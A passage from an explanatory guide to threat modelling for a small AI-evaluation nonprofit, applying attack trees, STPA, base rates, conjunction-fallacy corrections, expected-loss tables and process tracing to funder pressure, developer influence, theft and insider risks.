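Two later documents extend the list without filling this gap. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to protect research techniques and added six methods, including elicitation, in which somebody draws out secrets through friendly conversation at a conference. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's highest level of protection into requirements that take years to meet, such as special buildings and hardware. A small charity has little use for this standard, though the companies that the charity tests may need it.

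The trustees therefore add people with lawful aims to the threat model. The foundation may change its priorities, the ministry may want its own systems to look good, and the developer would like favourable results, while its rivals would like unfavourable ones. The trustees also list unintended pressures: evaluators prefer tests that are cheap to run, managers dislike upsetting a friendly partner, and everybody is behind schedule.

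### 3. Work backwards from each bad outcome

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised a simple way to build a threat model. His *Attack Trees* (1999) starts with an attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and lists ways to achieve it. A thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly in the first place. Each method then splits into smaller steps. At some branches any one step is enough (an OR node), and at others the attacker needs all of them (an AND node). To overhear the combination, for example, a thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud.

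Once the analyst puts a cost on each step, the tree gives the cost of the whole attack. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000 and is presumably a threat of violence. The raise adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest option.

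Many threats to the nonprofit involve no attacker, so the trustees replace attacks with decisions. Their tree for one bad outcome, that the public does not learn of a serious fault in the developer's model, looks like this:

- Nobody runs the test. Either of these is enough:
  - the director leaves it out of the annual plan;
  - the developer grants access too late, and the director moves the staff to other work.
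- Somebody runs the test, but the report plays down the fault. This needs both of these:
  - the lead evaluator softens the text;
  - the internal reviewer accepts the softer text.
- The report comes out too late to matter. One decision is enough:
  - the deputy director keeps agreeing to give the developer more time for comments.

The nonprofit had put all its effort into internal review, which guards the only branch that already needs two people. Schneier found the same kind of mistake among users of PGP, an email encryption program, who argued about key length although an attacker could much more easily record what a user typed. He also suggested marking each branch as legal or illegal. Every branch in the nonprofit's tree is legal, and the developer could trigger the last one with an email.

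Schneier advised giving the attack tree to someone else, who will think of branches its author missed. For computer attacks, analysts can now also use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Researchers have used it to put a probability on each step of a cyberattack. No such catalogue exists for the ways a funder or a deadline changes a report.

### Failures without an attacker

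STPA handles pressures better because it does not assume an adversary. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for engineers and includes a chapter on organisations. The analyst names the losses, draws a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back, looks for instructions that could be unsafe, and works out why each might happen. An instruction can be unsafe because somebody fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it run for too long or too short a time.

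In the nonprofit's diagram, the deputy director can extend the developer's time for comments. One extension is harmless, but repeated extensions can do harm. Nobody tells the deputy how many the developer has already had, or that a hospital is waiting for the result, so even a deputy who has never met the developer and has no wish to please it could grant too many.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods on an imaginary AI company pieced together from real companies' public documents. They explain that older techniques, such as fault trees, look for a broken part and an event that set off the accident, so they can miss harm that builds up slowly through ordinary work. They also found that the published policies named somebody who could widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to narrow it. The nonprofit has a similar gap, because the deputy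 can grant an extension but no one has the job of ending it.

STPA gives no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. In its basic form, it also covers little about motive, which matters when a determined developer might look for another way in after the trustees block the first. The trustees therefore use a tree for pathways with an actor and a control diagram for the others, such as deadline pressure.

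### 4. Set a base rate from comparable cases

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. People tend to ignore it when they have a good description. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite an experiment about a man with unusual tastes and several tattoos who is married to a performer. Participants thought he was more likely to be a trapeze artist than a lawyer or a librarian, although there are far more lawyers and librarians.

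To estimate the risk of pressure from the foundation, the trustees look at how often organisations with one dominant funder change their agenda without openly deciding to. They choose 30 such organisations before finding out what happened to any of them, because cases collected from the news would nearly all be scandals. Over five years, nine of the 30 made a lasting, unannounced change that suited the funder. Over 150 organisation-years, that is 6% a year.

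Theft is harder to estimate, because the trustees find no known case among 20 similar nonprofits over three years. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases is three divided by the number of observations. For 60 organisation-years, that is 5% a year, or 20% if victims discover only one theft in four. RAND's national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the trustees can learn very little from the lack of known cases.

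The trustees can use a rate from elsewhere for part of the risk. At the Manhattan Project's rate of at most one known spy per thousand staff, a 40-person organisation would have up to a 4% chance of employing one over several years, or about 1% a year. The trustees add 3% for outside hackers and careless staff, for a total of 4%. They find no usable count for the developer's influence over reports, so three people estimate that risk separately. Their estimates are 5%, 10% and 25%. The trustees use the middle figure and keep the other two as the range.

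### Why a vivid plot seems likelier than it is

Before the trustees estimate anything else, they need to know that people often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

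Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, but an extra detail can make a story fit better and so seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and they found that experts make it too. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and put it at 0.14% on average. Others estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended, and put it at 0.47% on average.

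Adding a motive to a claim, like adding a detail, can make it seem more likely, which matters for accusations of capture. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Similarly, "the foundation ended our biology grant because its chairman owns shares in the developer" may sound more convincing than "the foundation ended our biology grant", though it is less likely to be true.

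Researchers still argue about how much the conjunction fallacy matters outside the laboratory. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that fewer people made the error when they could earn a little money for a right answer, and far fewer when they could discuss it, especially in groups of three. Asking for a count instead of a percentage also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men. The preregistered replication *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with 1,032 participants, found that asking for counts reduces the error but does not remove it. Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced the error in judgements about people, though not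 in a task about poker chips. The trustees decide to make their estimates aloud in groups of three, and to ask "of 100 nonprofits like ours, how many would see this happen next year?"

They also split every plot into steps. Suppose a foreign agency wants to falsify one of the nonprofit's findings:

1. The agency chooses this nonprofit as a target during the year (10%).
2. If it does, it recruits or places somebody on the staff (20%).
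3. If it succeeds, that person gets to work on a report that matters (50%).
4. If so, the person alters the finding and no reviewer notices (10%).

The chance of the whole plot is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year. People find the story convincing because each step sounds possible on its own. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each step is twice as likely as the trustees think, the chance of the plot is 1.6% a year, sixteen times higher.

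Even when each plot is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be too high to ignore. If there are 50 independent plots, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. With 500 it would be 39%. But real plots share steps, so they aren't independent. If all 500 depend on the same agency choosing the nonprofit as a target, and the chance of that is 10%, their combined chance cannot exceed 10%, however many more variations are added.

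Tversky and Kahneman noted that using scenarios to judge probability can favour an outcome with one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A report can be softened in dozens of mundane ways that people rarely write scenarios about, so they may underestimate the risk.

### 5. Estimate, adjust and give ranges

The trustees adjust each base rate for what is unusual about their own case. The 6% for the foundation means odds of 6 to 94, and they think their short reserves and the approaching end of the grant double those odds to 12 to 94, or about 11%. For drift, they use the earlier formula for repeated decisions, and a 1.35% chance of lapsing at each monthly planning meeting gives 15% over a year. For a hidden agent who falsifies a finding, they think of five independent plots, each about as likely as the one above, which gives 0.5%. They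 use 50 plots for the upper end of the range.

| Pathway | Chance per year | Range | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access leads the nonprofit to bury or delay a finding about the developer | 10% | 5–25% | $4m | $400,000 |
| The foundation's preferences change the agenda unannounced | 11% | 5–20% | $2m | $220,000 |
| Somebody steals confidential material | 4% | 1–15% | $5m | $200,000 |
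| Promised tests lapse with no outside actor | 15% | 5–30% | $1m | $150,000 |
| The ministry uses its contract to keep a finding secret | 5% | 2–12% | $2m | $100,000 |
| A hidden agent falsifies a finding | 0.5% | 0.1–5% | $8m | $40,000 |

The expected loss in each row is the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Adding up the rows could overstate the total, because one bad year could appear in several of them.

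The ranking is uncertain. Theft would have the same expected loss as the developer's influence if its probability were 8% instead of 4%, which is well within the range. The hidden agent would also match it at the top of its own range. One assumption affects the ranking more than any of the probabilities do. The $5 million for theft counts only the nonprofit's own loss and assumes that the nonprofit uses the developer's models through the developer's servers. If the nonprofit kept a copy of an unreleased model's weights, and the trustees put the harm to everyone from a theft of those weights at $50 million, the expected loss would be $2 million a year and theft would rank first by a wide margin. The trustees can find out in an afternoon whether the nonprofit has a copy by asking the engineers what is on the machines.

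The ranking applies only to this kind of organisation. A company that trains frontier models has weights worth stealing and many customers, so theft would probably rank much higher for it, and pressure from any one funder lower.

### 6. Choose warning signs and the next review date

Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a chapter on leading indicators, signs that risk is rising before an accident happens. A good way to find them is to take each assumption in the analysis and ask what people would see if it stopped being true. The trustees choose five signs and name a person to watch each one:

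- A report on the developer runs more than 30 days later than the nonprofit's reports usually do.
- The staff have not run a fifth of the year's planned tests, and nobody has recorded a decision to drop them.
- The foundation or the ministry asks to see a draft on a subject it does not pay for.
- Two senior evaluators leave for the developer within a year.
- Somebody copies confidential files to a machine that should not hold them.

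A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. Suppose somebody delays 10% of reports to please the developer, and 80% of those reports run a month late, compared with 20% of honest ones. Of 100 reports, 8 of the 10 delayed to please the developer would be a month late, and so would 18 of the 90 honest ones. A late report therefore raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 8 in 26, or 31%, which justifies looking at the file but not accusing anyone.

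The trustees set the next review for 1 July 2027, before the foundation starts discussing renewal, and agree to meet sooner if a warning sign appears or the nonprofit takes on a large new contract. They also notice that they should have started looking for another funder a month ago.

### 7. Spend on defences by expected loss

For each defence, the trustees estimate how much it would lower the chance of a loss, then multiply that reduction by the size of the loss.

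| Defence | Cost per year | Change in chance | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms giving the developer 30 days to comment, after which the nonprofit may publish | $20,000 | Developer's influence, 10% to 6% | $160,000 | $8.00 |
| A public list each year of tests planned, run and dropped | $15,000 | Lapsed tests, 15% to 8% | $70,000 | $4.70 |
| Separate machines, hardware keys and access logs for confidential material | $60,000 | Theft, 4% to 2% | $100,000 | $1.70 |
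| A fundraiser to find a second large funder | $120,000 | Foundation's influence, 11% to 7% | $80,000 | $0.70 |
| A security firm's background checks on all staff | $100,000 | Hidden agent, 0.5% to 0.3% | $16,000 | $0.20 |

The cheapest defences come first partly because the nonprofit only has to write something down. The trustees hire a fundraiser, although it looks like a waste of money, because a new funder who stayed for three years would avoid $240,000 in losses for one year's cost. If the nonprofit did keep a copy of the weights, the separate machines would avoid $1 million in losses a year and belong at the top, though deleting the copy would be cheaper still.

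*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) shows that, under two common assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. For theft that limit is $74,000, so $60,000 is reasonable.

Expected loss treats a 10% chance of losing $800,000 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $8 million, but only the larger loss would close the nonprofit. The trustees should therefore spend somewhat more on rare disasters than the expected losses in the table would justify, though probably not the full $100,000 on background checks.

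### When a warning sign appears

In October 2027 the report on the developer's newest model is 70 days late, although the developer's time for comments ended in August. The staff suggest that the developer may have pressured somebody, the team may be overworked, or the evaluators may have found a real fault in their test. The trustees have only one case, so they cannot compare groups.

Political scientists face this problem when they explain a single war or revolution, and many use process tracing. They work out what each explanation implies about the sequence of events, then look for evidence of it. Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), distinguished four kinds of test that such evidence can provide.

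| Test | Example for "the developer caused the delay" | If the trustees find it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The developer objected before the delay began | The explanation survives | It is almost certainly wrong |
| Smoking gun | A message telling staff to hold the report until the developer renews access | It is almost certainly right | It is slightly weaker |
| Straw in the wind | The developer complained about an earlier report | It is slightly stronger | It is slightly weaker |
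| Doubly decisive | A complete record of who held the report and why | It is proved | It is ruled out |

After the late report, the trustees put the chance that the developer deliberately caused the delay at 31%. Suppose that a guilty developer would have objected beforehand 95% of the time, and that developers also object before half of honest delays. If there was no earlier objection, the chance falls to 4%. Suppose also that an inquiry would find an incriminating message in 20% of guilty cases and a misunderstood one in 1% of innocent cases. Finding one raises the chance from 31% to 90%, but finding none lowers it only to 26%. Anyone who complains or boasts that an inquiry "found no evidence" of interference should say whether that result lowers the chance a lot, as a missing objection does, or only slightly, as a missing message does.

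Hoop tests often take the least work, because they may need only dates. For example, dates alone cast doubt on the claim that the minister's letter caused the Alan Turing Institute's project closures.

Intelligence analysts use a related method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation is useless for choosing between them, however striking it is. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. In the nonprofit's case, the late report doesn't help because it fits all three explanations. If two reports on other companies are just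 as late, that fits overwork and counts against pressure from this developer.

Heuer meant the grid to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Experiments testing the grid have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues asked 24 people to work out what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship Iowa. The grid reduced the bias only among people without experience as professional analysts.

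David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami ran a larger test, with less encouraging results, for *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They trained some of 50 intelligence analysts in the method, then gave all 50 a problem with a known statistical answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained analysts'. In a related 2019 paper, Dhami, Mandel and Ian Belton reported that the trained analysts had skipped some of the steps. They also found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias.

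Simple arithmetic worked much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The trustees should therefore use the grid to check that nobody has forgotten an explanation, and get their probabilities from several people who estimate separately.

### Where the method is weak

The trustees' 6% comes from a list of 30 organisations that nobody has compiled. A real nonprofit would probably find a handful of well-documented cases and argue about whether they were comparable. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to put numbers on the loss of control over AI, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no agreed way to split the pathway into steps. Their caution is reasonable, and a table of dollar figures can make guesses look like measurements.

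Numerical estimates are useful because they show which guess matters. If the trustees had rated theft "medium" and the developer's influence "high", they would not have seen that the order of the two risks depended on whether a copy of the weights was on their machines. When two ranges overlap almost completely, however, the ranking means little, and the nonprofit is better off buying the cheap defence against each danger than arguing about which is worse.

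Undiscovered cases distort the estimates in more than one direction. Spies go undetected, as do most softened reports and most decisions not to propose a test. A modeller who multiplies the rate of theft by four to allow for undiscovered cases should check how the same allowance would change the other rows.

The people who build a threat model may depend on the funders it covers. A nonprofit's director will hesitate to write "11% chance that the foundation changes our agenda" in a document that the foundation might read. Outside experts have interests too. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies and four more had done so in the past. They were well placed to judge how a thief might steal weights, but a panel like that would be a poor choice to estimate how often AI companies put pressure on their evaluators. Security firms have an incentive to overstate the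 risk of spying, since they earn more when clients fear it. Two nonprofits with different funders could write the funding rows for each other, so that neither director has to estimate the influence of their own funders. This would take a few days of staff time.
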